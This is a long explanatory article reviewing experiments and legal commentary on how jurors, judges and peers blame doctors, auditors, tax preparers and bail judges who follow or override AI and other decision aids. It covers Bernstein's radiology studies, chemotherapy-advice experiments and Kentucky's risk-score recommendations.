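The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working changes the verdict. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes an experiment in which 282 people all read about a brain bleed that the radiologist had missed and the software had correctly flagged. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

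In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the flag already visible, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without the software, then again after seeing the flag, and found nothing either time. Only 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) sided with the patient in that version. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

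The first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, so the harsh judgment of a radiologist who overrides the AI seems to replicate. The second is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI, which suggests that reading the scan first may remove the whole penalty. That comparison is tentative, though, because the groups come from separate experiments and the new experiment had no condition without AI.

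The result does not fit well with the idea that people blame Ames more because she had more chance to avoid the harm. A radiologist who reads a scan twice has an extra chance to avoid it, yet jurors blamed that radiologist less. The additional care may have impressed them, or they may have valued an opinion formed before the software could influence it. The experiment varied both at once, so separating them would require a case in which the radiologist reads the scan twice with the flag visible both times. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms that the study did not explore the reasons for the jurors' judgments.

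Other evidence suggests that people care whether the doctor or the AI makes the diagnosis first. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 62.8% said they would most trust a diagnosis by a doctor working alone. Another 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnoses and then consults AI, and only 7.8% chose AI that diagnoses and has a doctor check the result. But the survey asked about trust in advance, not blame for a mistake.

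It is unknown whether reading first would also help when the software misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). A hospital that asks for a first opinion creates a record that could plausibly help or hurt someone in Bell's position. If he found nothing on his own and the software then agreed, the record would show that he hadn't simply left the work to the machine. It could hurt him if he first reported a bleed and then withdrew it because the software found none, since it would show that he had the right answer and gave it up.

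### Advice to depart from standard care

The radiologists only had to say whether something was on the scan. Treatment decisions are more complicated because an aid can recommend something most doctors wouldn't do. A doctor who follows that recommendation departs from normal practice, and one who overrides it can cite normal practice as a defence.

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice, using a chemotherapy scenario that legal scholars had already published. A woman has ovarian cancer, and the AI system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. A doctor who rejects the advice gives the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with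 US and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with German physicians.

Higher ratings mean that people found the decision more reasonable, and so blamed the doctor less:

| Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
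| Accepted nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The journal prints the German physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. But that doctor also gave the patient five times the normal dose, which would look bad even with no software involved. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose helps isolate the effect of overriding. Among US adults in 2023, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the software had recommended it and 5.03 if it hadn't. For doctors who gave the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Following the advice therefore raised the rating by 0.42 points at either dose. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, whether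 or not the doctor had followed the software.

A doctor who rejects standard advice loses 0.42 points for going against the software and 0.29 for departing from the normal dose, or 0.71 in total. One who rejects nonstandard advice also loses 0.42 but gains 0.29 for keeping to the normal dose, and the remaining 0.13 is too small to distinguish from no difference. People still gave weight to the software's nonstandard advice, but this roughly cancelled out their preference for normal treatment.

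In 2020, following the advice raised ratings more (by 1.22 points), and so did giving the standard dose (by 0.68). Accepting nonstandard advice was therefore rated 0.54 points higher than rejecting it, a small but statistically significant difference. Tobia and colleagues checked whether these averages concealed two groups, one that cared only about the software and one that cared only about normal practice, and didn't find them. The ratings had a single peak in each condition, and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the middle of the importance scale.

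Both teams describe the two responses to nonstandard advice as equivalent, but their test was generous because they counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as negligible. In the 2023 US sample, the difference between the two responses to standard advice was only about 0.44 standard deviations, and nobody considers that difference negligible. It is safer to conclude that people don't judge the two responses to nonstandard advice very differently.

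Tobia and colleagues also expected the incentive to follow AI to grow as its use became more common. When they asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, the answers showed the same pattern as the ratings of reasonableness, which suggests that people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think is usual. Three years later, the difference in ratings between doctors who followed standard advice and those who rejected it had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71. A change in the question's wording or in who took part may explain the drop, so it isn't good evidence of a decline, but it doesn't support the prediction.

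The 2020 study also excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed it because they failed comprehension checks. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, so some versions may have been harder to understand than others. The results held when the researchers included everyone. In the 2023 study, the final US sample of 1,202 was only about half of the 2,291 people who took part.

With no unaided doctor in either experiment, the 0.42 points could be shielding, a penalty or some of each.

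### Lay jurors and medical experts

Tacconelli and colleagues asked 248 physicians at four German academic hospitals to imagine themselves as medical experts in court, because German courts rely on such experts where American courts use juries. The lay participants imagined being jurors. For standard advice, the gap between accepting and rejecting it was 0.72 points among the physicians, almost exactly the same as among US laypeople, even though doctors know how often good clinicians disagree with a machine.

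The physicians were much more lenient overall. Their ratings averaged 0.67 points higher than those of US laypeople, and even their lowest-rated decision scored 5.31, higher than any decision scored with German laypeople. This leniency more likely comes from their profession than from being German, because German laypeople were slightly stricter than Americans. Pezzo's medical students were also more lenient than other students. If medical experts judged these cases instead of jurors, doctors might be blamed less for all errors but still be better off following the aid.

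The physicians also seemed to give the software more weight when it recommended something unusual. They rated the two doses almost identically when the doctor had followed its advice, but rated the nonstandard dose 0.48 points lower when the doctor had overridden it. A recommendation from the hospital's system may have been enough for them to excuse an unusual treatment. Among German laypeople, by contrast, following the software raised the rating by 0.30 points for the standard dose and only 0.07 for the nonstandard one.

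Such details are uncertain because only about 60 physicians read each version. Among the physicians, accepting nonstandard advice had a 0.28-point advantage over rejecting it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.75, so the true gap could be as large as the one for standard advice. The physicians also volunteered without pay and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts.

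### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Most of these participants read a short scenario and answered alone. A real jury spends days on a case, hears expert witnesses for each side, and has to reach a verdict together. Arkes's filmed trial came closest to those conditions, and it produced the weakest evidence that defying an aid changes the verdict. Jurors with more to think about may pay less attention to the aid. The result may equally be due to the year of the study or the type of aid, since the Alvarado Score is much simpler than an AI system.

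Deliberation could enlarge a difference between individuals. Suppose a court drew 12-person juries at random from Bernstein's participants, and each jury adopted the view that more than half its members held at the start. The share of juries siding with the patient would be 39% if the software had missed the bleed, 56% if there was no software, and 92% if the software had found it. The 16.6-point penalty among individuals would become 36 points among juries. But deliberation could also shrink the difference, for instance if a juror who knew from experience how often medical alerts are false persuaded the rest.

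Expert witnesses might matter more. Tobia and colleagues note that one expert would normally defend taking the AI's advice and another would criticise it, and that nobody knows whether laypeople tend to side with one of them. A competent defence expert would surely mention a 50% false discovery rate. If so, Bernstein's participants who learned the error rates are more like a real jury than those who didn't, and the penalty in a real trial may be closer to the smaller figures. But the patient's expert would have good reason to quote the software's overall accuracy instead, and no experiment has yet given jurors both numbers.

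Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, usually out of public view, which is one reason researchers use invented cases. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' opinions still matter because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. If a hospital's lawyers believe that an ignored flag will look terrible in court, they may pay more to avoid a trial, even if they are wrong.

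All of these figures also describe cases in which a patient has been harmed. A doctor's overall risk of being sued depends both on these figures and on how likely harm is. If she is very confident that the software is wrong, she may reduce that risk by overriding it, even though she would be in a worse position if she were mistaken.

### Losing standing for using an aid at all

Doctors may also be thought less skilled for using a decision aid at all, even if they always follow it. In Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, students imagined themselves as patients with a possible ankle fracture or a blood clot in the leg. They read about a doctor who used no aid, an unnamed program, or a program from a prestigious medical centre. The researchers repeated the ankle experiment with 74 real patients in a clinic waiting room.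 In a fourth experiment, 131 medical students judged a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or defied one by treating the patient more or less aggressively than it recommended. In all four experiments, participants thought the doctor with no aid had the greatest diagnostic ability, and in the fourth this held even against doctors who defied the aid.

Practising clinicians judge each other in a similar way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to assess a doctor recommending a new diabetes drug. On a scale from 1 to 7, the doctor's clinical skill scored 5.93 with no AI, 4.99 if the doctor used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 if the doctor relied on it as the main tool for making one. The clinicians thought less of a colleague who used generative AI even though they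 considered it moderately useful for making assessments accurate. The participants were self-selected from a mailing list of about 4,000.

The public reacts less strongly to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed fictitious advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 US adults. On a 5-point scale, rated competence averaged 3.85 when the advertisement didn't mention AI and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Even a doctor who used AI only for administration was somewhat less appealing.

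If jurors shared this low opinion of doctors who use aids, they would blame both Ames and Bell more. The asymmetry would stay the same, but the shielding effect would shrink and the override penalty would grow. Some of the penalty that Bernstein measured could be a penalty for using AI at all, but probably not most of it, because participants blamed the radiologist whose software also missed the bleed no more than the one without software.

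When a hospital has already installed the software, peers and jurors seem to prefer that doctors form their own judgment before consulting it. Clinicians thought better of a colleague who used AI to check a decision than of one who started from it, and mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan first. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* describes a survey of 600 women having routine mammograms in Milan, who considered hypothetical reports in which AI agreed or disagreed with the radiologist. Their trust fell when the two disagreed. A radiologist who contradicts the software may therefore still lose some of a patient's trust as soon as the patient sees both opinions, before anyone has established which was right.

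## Auditors, tax preparers and the legal standard of care

Unlike a doctor's patients and colleagues, who can think less of her for any reason, a court must apply a test. A professional is negligent only if her work fell below the *standard of care*. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from a surgeons' society, defines this as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. Auditors, who check and report on whether a company's accounts are sound, face a similar test. Investors who lose money after an auditor approves false accounts can hold the auditor responsible only if the audit was substandard. But Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that the consequences of a failed audit can change the standard jurors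 apply, so outcome bias can affect the test itself.

Few jurors know how a competent radiologist reads a scan, so expert witnesses usually have to tell them. Kentucky's highest court upheld its long-standing rule that such testimony is usually needed, in a case about a man who had a stroke after a medical procedure, according to the American Medical Association article *Top court*. An expert can describe what most practitioners do, or point to published guidelines or the employer's own procedures. None of these normally settles the standard of care on its own. A guideline is evidence of what the profession recommends. An employer's procedure is evidence of what the organisation considered careful before any lawsuit, and a lawyer can ask why the employee did less.

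Tacconelli and colleagues describe a shift in the United States and Germany from judging doctors by customary practice towards asking what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law influence many US courts, also moved from custom towards reasonable care. English courts still rely on two older cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what she did and their view stands up to logical scrutiny.

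### Customary care, whatever the AI recommends

In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen predicted how malpractice law would treat a doctor who uses AI. They worked through eight scenarios, as AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* recounts. The AI recommends standard or nonstandard care, it is right or wrong, and the doctor follows or overrides it. (The chemotherapy case that Tobia and colleagues tested comes from this work.) The patient does well in four of the scenarios, so nobody has a claim. These are the other four:

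| AI's recommendation | Doctor | Treatment given | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Follows | Standard | Not liable |
| Standard care, right for this patient | Overrides | Nonstandard | Liable |
| Nonstandard care, wrong for this patient | Follows | Nonstandard | Liable |
| Nonstandard care, right for this patient | Overrides | Standard | Not liable |

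The last two columns match in every row, so the AI's recommendation doesn't affect liability. A doctor is liable only if an unusual treatment harms the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the safest way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. They saw this as a drawback, because doctors would then ignore the AI when it had found something better than standard care.

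On this view, there is no general penalty for overriding an algorithm's recommendation. Mock jurors have been more forgiving of doctors who follow unusual advice than the prediction implies. But a judge can end a case before it reaches a jury if the doctor plainly gave standard care.

The prediction also depends on what competent doctors do, which can change. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI for confirmation was still the safest course, but that jurors might come to see following it as the reasonable choice. Her team's focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union found that surgeons did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so (Medical Economics 2025). If most competent doctors routinely followed a program, overriding it would become the unusual choice. Even then, many American courts accept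 the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, which could for some years protect doctors who kept to older methods.

The scenarios fit treatment better than diagnosis. A doctor choosing a dose can point to the customary one, but a doctor who reports a bleeding brain as normal has no custom to point to. A New York appeal reported by NY Daily Record (2026) illustrates the difference, although it involved no AI. A doctor had reviewed a series of lung X-rays and failed to identify an abnormality as potentially cancerous. The trial judge instructed the jury about errors of judgment, and the jury found that the doctor had not been negligent. The appeal court reversed. It held that the instruction is for doctors who chose between medically acceptable alternatives, and that this patient's only complaint was that the doctor had assessed the X-rays without due care.

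Ames, who missed the bleed that her software had flagged, would probably face the same difficulty. She could not defend "no bleed" as one of two acceptable answers, so she would have to show that she had read the scan carefully, which the flag would make harder.

### A recommendation on the record

Without the software, the patient's expert would have to persuade jurors that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. The software's record lets the patient's lawyer show them when the warning appeared and perhaps the spot it marked, so Ames cannot claim that nobody raised the possibility. She also has to explain why she dismissed a warning from a tool her own hospital chose. The software stores its output automatically, but her reasons are in the file only if she wrote them down.

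Despite the flag, the legal question would still be what a reasonable physician would have done. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Medical Economics (2025) that he did not expect patients to argue that whatever the AI recommends is the standard of care. Ames's expert could testify that careful radiologists dismiss false flags every day. Bell could still be found liable despite having agreed with the software, which had missed the bleed. According to a commentary in Physicians Practice (2026), an "AI told me so" defence is unlikely to satisfy a court, particularly if the doctor exercised no independent judgment.

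There is no known case from 2025 or 2026 whose outcome depended on a professional's departure from an AI recommendation. Experts cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) say there are few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. In England, NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* states that case law has not yet clarified the standard for care that involves AI, and that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* still govern.

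NHS Resolution lists some questions that a claim might raise, such as whether the clinician failed to apply their own judgment or disregarded the system's known limitations. These are mainly complaints about following a recommendation too readily. But it also advises health-service organisations to document any reasons for following or overriding a recommendation, which would help Ames if she had good ones. Sánchez adds that the reason for accepting a recommendation should be something other than the fact that the system produced it.

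Professional regulators also receive few complaints. HSJ (2026) reports that the General Medical Council received eight about doctors' allegedly inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints without an investigation. The Nursing and Midwifery Council had four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. The reported figures do not show whether any of these cases concerned an override.

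The American Medical Association wants legislators to act on liability for AI errors before the courts do. In November 2026 it called for laws protecting physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when physicians are required to use a product. The same article describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

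The association's proposal would help Bell, whose software was wrong, but it might do nothing for Ames, whose software worked. If so, it would increase the shielding effect and leave any override penalty in place, which would widen the gap between the two.

### When a firm's own tool becomes the yardstick

Accounting researchers began testing how courts treat decision aids decades before the same question arose about AI in hospitals. Audit firms had been facing expensive lawsuits, and some introduced aids partly so that their staff would work to a standard the firms could defend in court. But a plaintiff could use the same standard against an auditor who had not met it.

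Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, found that 82 US judges from courts that hear a broad range of cases relied on an audit firm's internal guidance when evaluating claims by injured parties. A firm that writes such guidance therefore helps define what counts as a careful audit, at least for its own staff.

In *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995) had American judges read about an alleged audit failure and assess the auditor's culpability. The study compared auditors who had used a decision aid with auditors who had none. In an analytical procedure, an auditor compares the figures in the accounts with the figures she expects and looks for the cause of any discrepancy. If sales have doubled but delivery costs have not changed, for example,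 some of the sales may be fictitious.

The researchers predicted that judges would hold the firm less liable if the auditor had used the aid fully, and more liable if she had used it incompletely. Incomplete use did increase liability, but full use gave no protection when the aid failed to isolate the error in the accounts. Bernstein found the same pattern among mock jurors in radiology. The judges may have treated full use as the minimum expected of an auditor, so that it earned her no credit and anything less counted against her.

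However, using a tool incompletely differs somewhat from overriding it. An auditor who considers a recommendation and rejects it has exercised judgment, while one who skips half the steps may have been lazy, so some of the penalty could be for laziness. Still, the result suggests that professional judges, and not only laypeople, may penalise someone for departing from a tool that her employer has adopted.

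### Does the aid's reliability matter?

If overriders are treated more harshly because of the evidence they ignored, the added harshness should depend on how reliable the aid was. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002, *The Accounting Review*) tested this by asking actual jurors to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against an auditor. The jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding a highly reliable aid than for using no aid, and less responsible for relying on it, even though it had turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to their judgments.

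This is roughly how jurors would behave if they blamed auditors for the risks they knowingly took. Suppose that half of all accounts of a certain kind contain a serious error, and that an auditor with no other evidence approves one. These are the chances that it contains an error:

| | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The aid found no problem | 5% | 40% |
| No aid | 50% | 50% |
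| The aid gave a warning | 95% | 60% |

With the better aid, an auditor who follows an all-clear takes a much smaller risk than one working alone, and an auditor who ignores a warning takes a much larger risk. With the poorer aid, all three auditors take similar risks, so there is little reason to treat them differently.

The results for the unreliable aid also help answer a question that most experiments on doctors leave open, whether observers object to disobedience or to ignoring a correct answer. If jurors objected to disobedience itself, they should have blamed an auditor for overriding even a poor aid, but Lowe and colleagues found virtually no effect. Bernstein's work on the missed brain bleed suggests the same conclusion, since the override penalty disappeared once participants learned that half of the software's flags were false.

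The study of tax preparers only partly fits this pattern. In Rufus's *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, 226 qualified jurors considered a hypothetical negligence suit over a failed tax return. Using an aid reduced the preparer's liability if he had followed its recommendation and increased that liability if he had overridden it, whether or not the aid was reliable.

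The sample may have been too small to show a difference. Comparing two levels of reliability takes at least five groups: one in which the preparer has no aid and, for each level, one in which the preparer follows the aid and one in which the preparer overrides it. If 226 people were split evenly, each group would have about 45, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. The subject may also matter, because jurors who think of tax as a set of fixed rules may trust a program to apply them regardless of what they are told about its record. Jurors were also more likely to award damages against a large firm, so they were probably considering more than the quality of the preparer's work.

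These are the results of the studies that compared different uses of an aid:

| Study | Who judged | Shielding effect | Override penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | US judges | None found | Yes, for incomplete use |
| Lowe and colleagues, reliable aid | Jurors | Yes | Yes |
| Lowe and colleagues, unreliable aid | Jurors | Almost none | Almost none |
| Rufus, either level of reliability | Jurors | Yes | Yes |

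Whenever the aid made a difference, the auditor or preparer fared better by following it. The evidence of a penalty for overriding an aid is more consistent here than in the experiments on doctors, perhaps because an audit aid more obviously reflects how the firm wants the work done. But the experiments are old, and their hypothetical cases can't reproduce the dispute over an aid's reliability in a real trial. There, an auditor who overrode a poor aid benefits from its poor record only if her lawyer can prove it.

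### What auditors do when they expect a lawsuit

The evidence so far concerns people judging a professional afterwards, but Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, studied the professionals themselves. They gave 118 audit practitioners a case with a decision aid and varied both the risk of a lawsuit and the *internal control risk*, which is the risk that the company's own checks would fail to catch an error in its accounts.

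The auditors relied more on the aid when either risk was high. When both were high, the threat of litigation made them think more about whether they could defend their decision legally. This concern increased their reliance on the aid, even as they became less confident in the quality of their judgments.

The researchers had also made the aid's recommendation unrealistic, according to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a fuller summary of the same experiment. The summary reports that the auditors nevertheless appeared to defer to the recommendation when both risks were high. Those who relied on it relatively heavily had little confidence in their final decisions, but believed that using the aid and relying on it would help them in court.

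This is hard to explain as simple trust in the machine, because people who follow an aid because they think it is right should feel more confident when they rely on it, and these auditors felt less confident. They behaved more like the doctor who suspects that her software is wrong but follows it to stay out of trouble. The experiment therefore connects the expectation of blame with deference, which studies of jurors cannot do because their subjects have no decision of their own to defend.

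Fear of legal consequences was probably not the only influence. High control risk also increased reliance, perhaps because auditors who distrust a company's books want any help available. The researchers measured auditors' beliefs about court but didn't vary them, so some auditors may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. But Gomaa and colleagues did vary the risk of a lawsuit, and a higher risk by itself increased reliance.

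The auditors may have expected too much protection. Jurors in the experiment by Lowe and colleagues gave almost no credit for following an unreliable aid, and judges in the study by Anderson and colleagues gave none even for using an aid fully. An auditor who accepts an unrealistic recommendation to protect herself in court could find that it gives her little protection. But she bases her decision on the blame she anticipates, and she won't learn how a court would see it until it is too late to change it.

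In practice, the more common complaint was that auditors relied too little on the aids. The auditors attributed this mainly to doubts about the aids' accuracy and a lack of refresher training. A firm might respond by improving the aids' accuracy and providing more training, which would give its staff better reasons to follow the aids. If jurors do respond to reliability, though, these improvements would also increase the risk of being held liable for overriding an aid in the cases where it was still wrong.

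Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of psychiatric medicine, were similarly wary of the legal risk if their own assessments did not match the AI's recommendation. One asked what would happen if a suicide-risk tool flagged a patient and the doctor then formed their own impression after talking to the patient. Interviews cannot show whether this worry would change a doctor's decision, as the threat of a lawsuit changed the auditors' decisions.

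## Judges and risk scores

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge often has only a few minutes and little information, so many courts provide a *pretrial risk score*, an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Like a doctor or an auditor, a judge can go against the score and turn out to be wrong, and some judges also have to win elections.

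The scores are often simple sums. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the 12 questions that Kentucky started using in March 2011. A pending case adds 7 points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse adds 2. A total of 0 to 5 counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with a pending case, a history of drug abuse, a prior misdemeanour conviction, a prior felony conviction and no verified means of support has 13 points and counts as moderate risk. If he were also on probation for the felony, he would have 14 and count as high risk. Judges heard the risk level but not the number of points.

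To turn such a score into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

In 2021 the legal scholar Harry Surden argued that judges have an incentive not to override risk-score recommendations. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes his example of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can attack the judge because there was "a seemingly precise prediction score in the record". Surden thought it safer for the judge to adopt the recommendation and cite the score to justify the decision. His argument predicts both an override penalty and a shielding effect.

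It applies only to releases, because a mistaken detention stays hidden:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | What people see if the decision was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | A new crime, but the judge followed the recommendation |
| Detain | Release | A new crime, after the judge rejected a warning |
| Release | Detain | Nothing |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing |

A judge can always avoid blame by detaining people. If Surden is right, releasing someone carries less risk of blame when the tool recommends release and more when it recommends detention. The tool's effect on the jail population would then depend on which recommendation it gives more often.

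### A survey about a drunk driver

Ozer and colleagues tested the public's side of this argument. Their respondents read about a judge who sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation instead of prison. The man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. (This is a sentencing decision and not a bail decision, but the judge still has to choose between locking someone up and letting him go.)

The control group read that the judge had decided alone. The other groups read that the judge had received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge overrode. Respondents then rated how much the judge was to blame, from 1 to 10. Before analysing the answers, the researchers registered their predictions that following the algorithm would reduce blame and overriding it would increase blame.

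Their first study combined two US samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the judge who followed the algorithm received about 9 points more blame than the judge who decided alone, and the judge who overrode it received about 6 points more. That gives a shielding effect of minus 9, an override penalty of 6 and a blame asymmetry of minus 3, which was not statistically significant.

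The margin of error on the asymmetry is about 5 points either way, calculated roughly from the published effect sizes and the likely size of each group. Respondents may really have been somewhat harsher on the judge who followed the algorithm, but they are unlikely to have been more than about 2 points harsher on the one who overrode it. This is good evidence against a large asymmetry in this scenario.

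Even the increases of 6 and 9 points were small, and they had no detectable effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge. Advice from the probation officer made about as much difference as advice from the algorithm. When the algorithm had recommended probation, respondents put some blame on it, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

The second study, with 1,423 new respondents, compared only judges who decided alone, judges who followed the algorithm and judges who overrode it. The differences in blame were in the same direction as before, but smaller and no longer significant. About 60% of the people who started this study failed an attention check and were dropped, so the results describe fairly careful readers. Less careful readers might react more strongly to the mere fact that the judge had ignored a warning.

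Some respondents did react as Surden predicted. The second study asked people how much they distrusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. Trust in experts made almost no difference when the judge decided alone. Only the most trusting respondents, a minority of the sample, blamed the judge who overrode the algorithm more than the judge who decided alone. The rest seem to have thought it reasonable for a judge to reject an expert's opinion.

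Among people who read that the judge had followed the algorithm, the most trusting gave about 17% less blame than the least trusting, though this relationship was not statistically significant.

The study also suggests why following the algorithm didn't protect the judge. People who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to make the familiar complaint that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said this blamed the judge more. In their comments, respondents often stressed that deciding was the judge's job, and one wrote that judges "hold the office".

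The researchers estimated that this view accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm. That estimate is uncertain, because the extra blame in the second study was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents also said how the judge should have decided only after learning that a pedestrian had died, so some may have blamed the judge first and then concluded that the judge had relied too heavily on the algorithm. Ozer and colleagues note that this kind of analysis is vulnerable to such problems and that the result was not very robust.

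Mock jurors, by contrast, were clearly harsher on a radiologist who had overridden correct software. The difference may come from what each professional could have known. A bleed is already on the scan when the software flags it, so a radiologist who looks again might see it, whereas a judge can't check a prediction about a future crime this way. People may also see how much mercy an offender deserves as a moral question, on which an algorithm has no special authority. Researchers could test these ideas by giving the same people matched stories about both professions.

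### How Kentucky judges responded to a recommendation

The survey measured how members of the public evaluate a judge, so it can't show what reaction judges expect or whether that expectation changes their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides better evidence on decisions, from about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky.

Kentucky judges made bail decisions by telephone. Within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer called the judge to describe the case and could also mention the defendant's risk level. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended *lenient bail*, meaning release without a requirement to post money, for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and didn't change how officers calculated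 the score.

This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If recommendations matter only because judges learn about risk from them, the new law should have changed nothing, since judges could already learn the risk level. If a recommendation also lessens the consequences of a mistake for the judge who follows it, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

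Their rate of lenient bail, which started at 31%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants. But these groups differ in many ways, so Albright also compared nearly identical defendants on either side of the line between 13 points (moderate risk, with a recommendation) and 14 points (high risk, without one).

After the law, crossing that line from high to moderate risk raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points, but not all of this came from the recommendation. A judge might be more lenient because the officer said "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the line were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

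There was one more complication. Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the conversation, whereas afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges hearing the word "moderate" for the first time. Albright estimated how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where defendants on both sides received the same recommendation:

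| Increase in lenient bail from crossing the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From moderate to low risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| From high to moderate risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Only the label could have caused the change at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. The earlier gap was 80% as large as the later one, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases.

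If the whole 6.5-point gap at the higher line came from judges using the label in 80% of cases, the label would have an effect of about 8.1 points if judges used it in every case. The law could then have added at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points, by making the label compulsory. This leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Just above the line, 16% of defendants received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the line.

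The calculation assumes that judges used the risk level equally often at both lines. It also relies on less than three months of data from before the law, so the earlier gaps are fairly uncertain. Albright supports the result with a separate check on people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about these people from the label "low risk", yet the rate of lenient bail in this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

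A similar change may have happened in reverse in immigration detention. Albright cites David Hausman's finding that the US immigration agency's release rate fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the effect of the recommendation is harder to isolate there than in Kentucky.

### Was it fear of blame?

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability, in the broad sense of the harm a mistake would do to their reputation. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", which had set the recommendation. This resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a recommendation changes how much an error harms the person deciding. But Albright inferred the reduced liability from a change in behaviour that new information about risk couldn't easily explain, and didn't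 measure what judges thought would happen to them.

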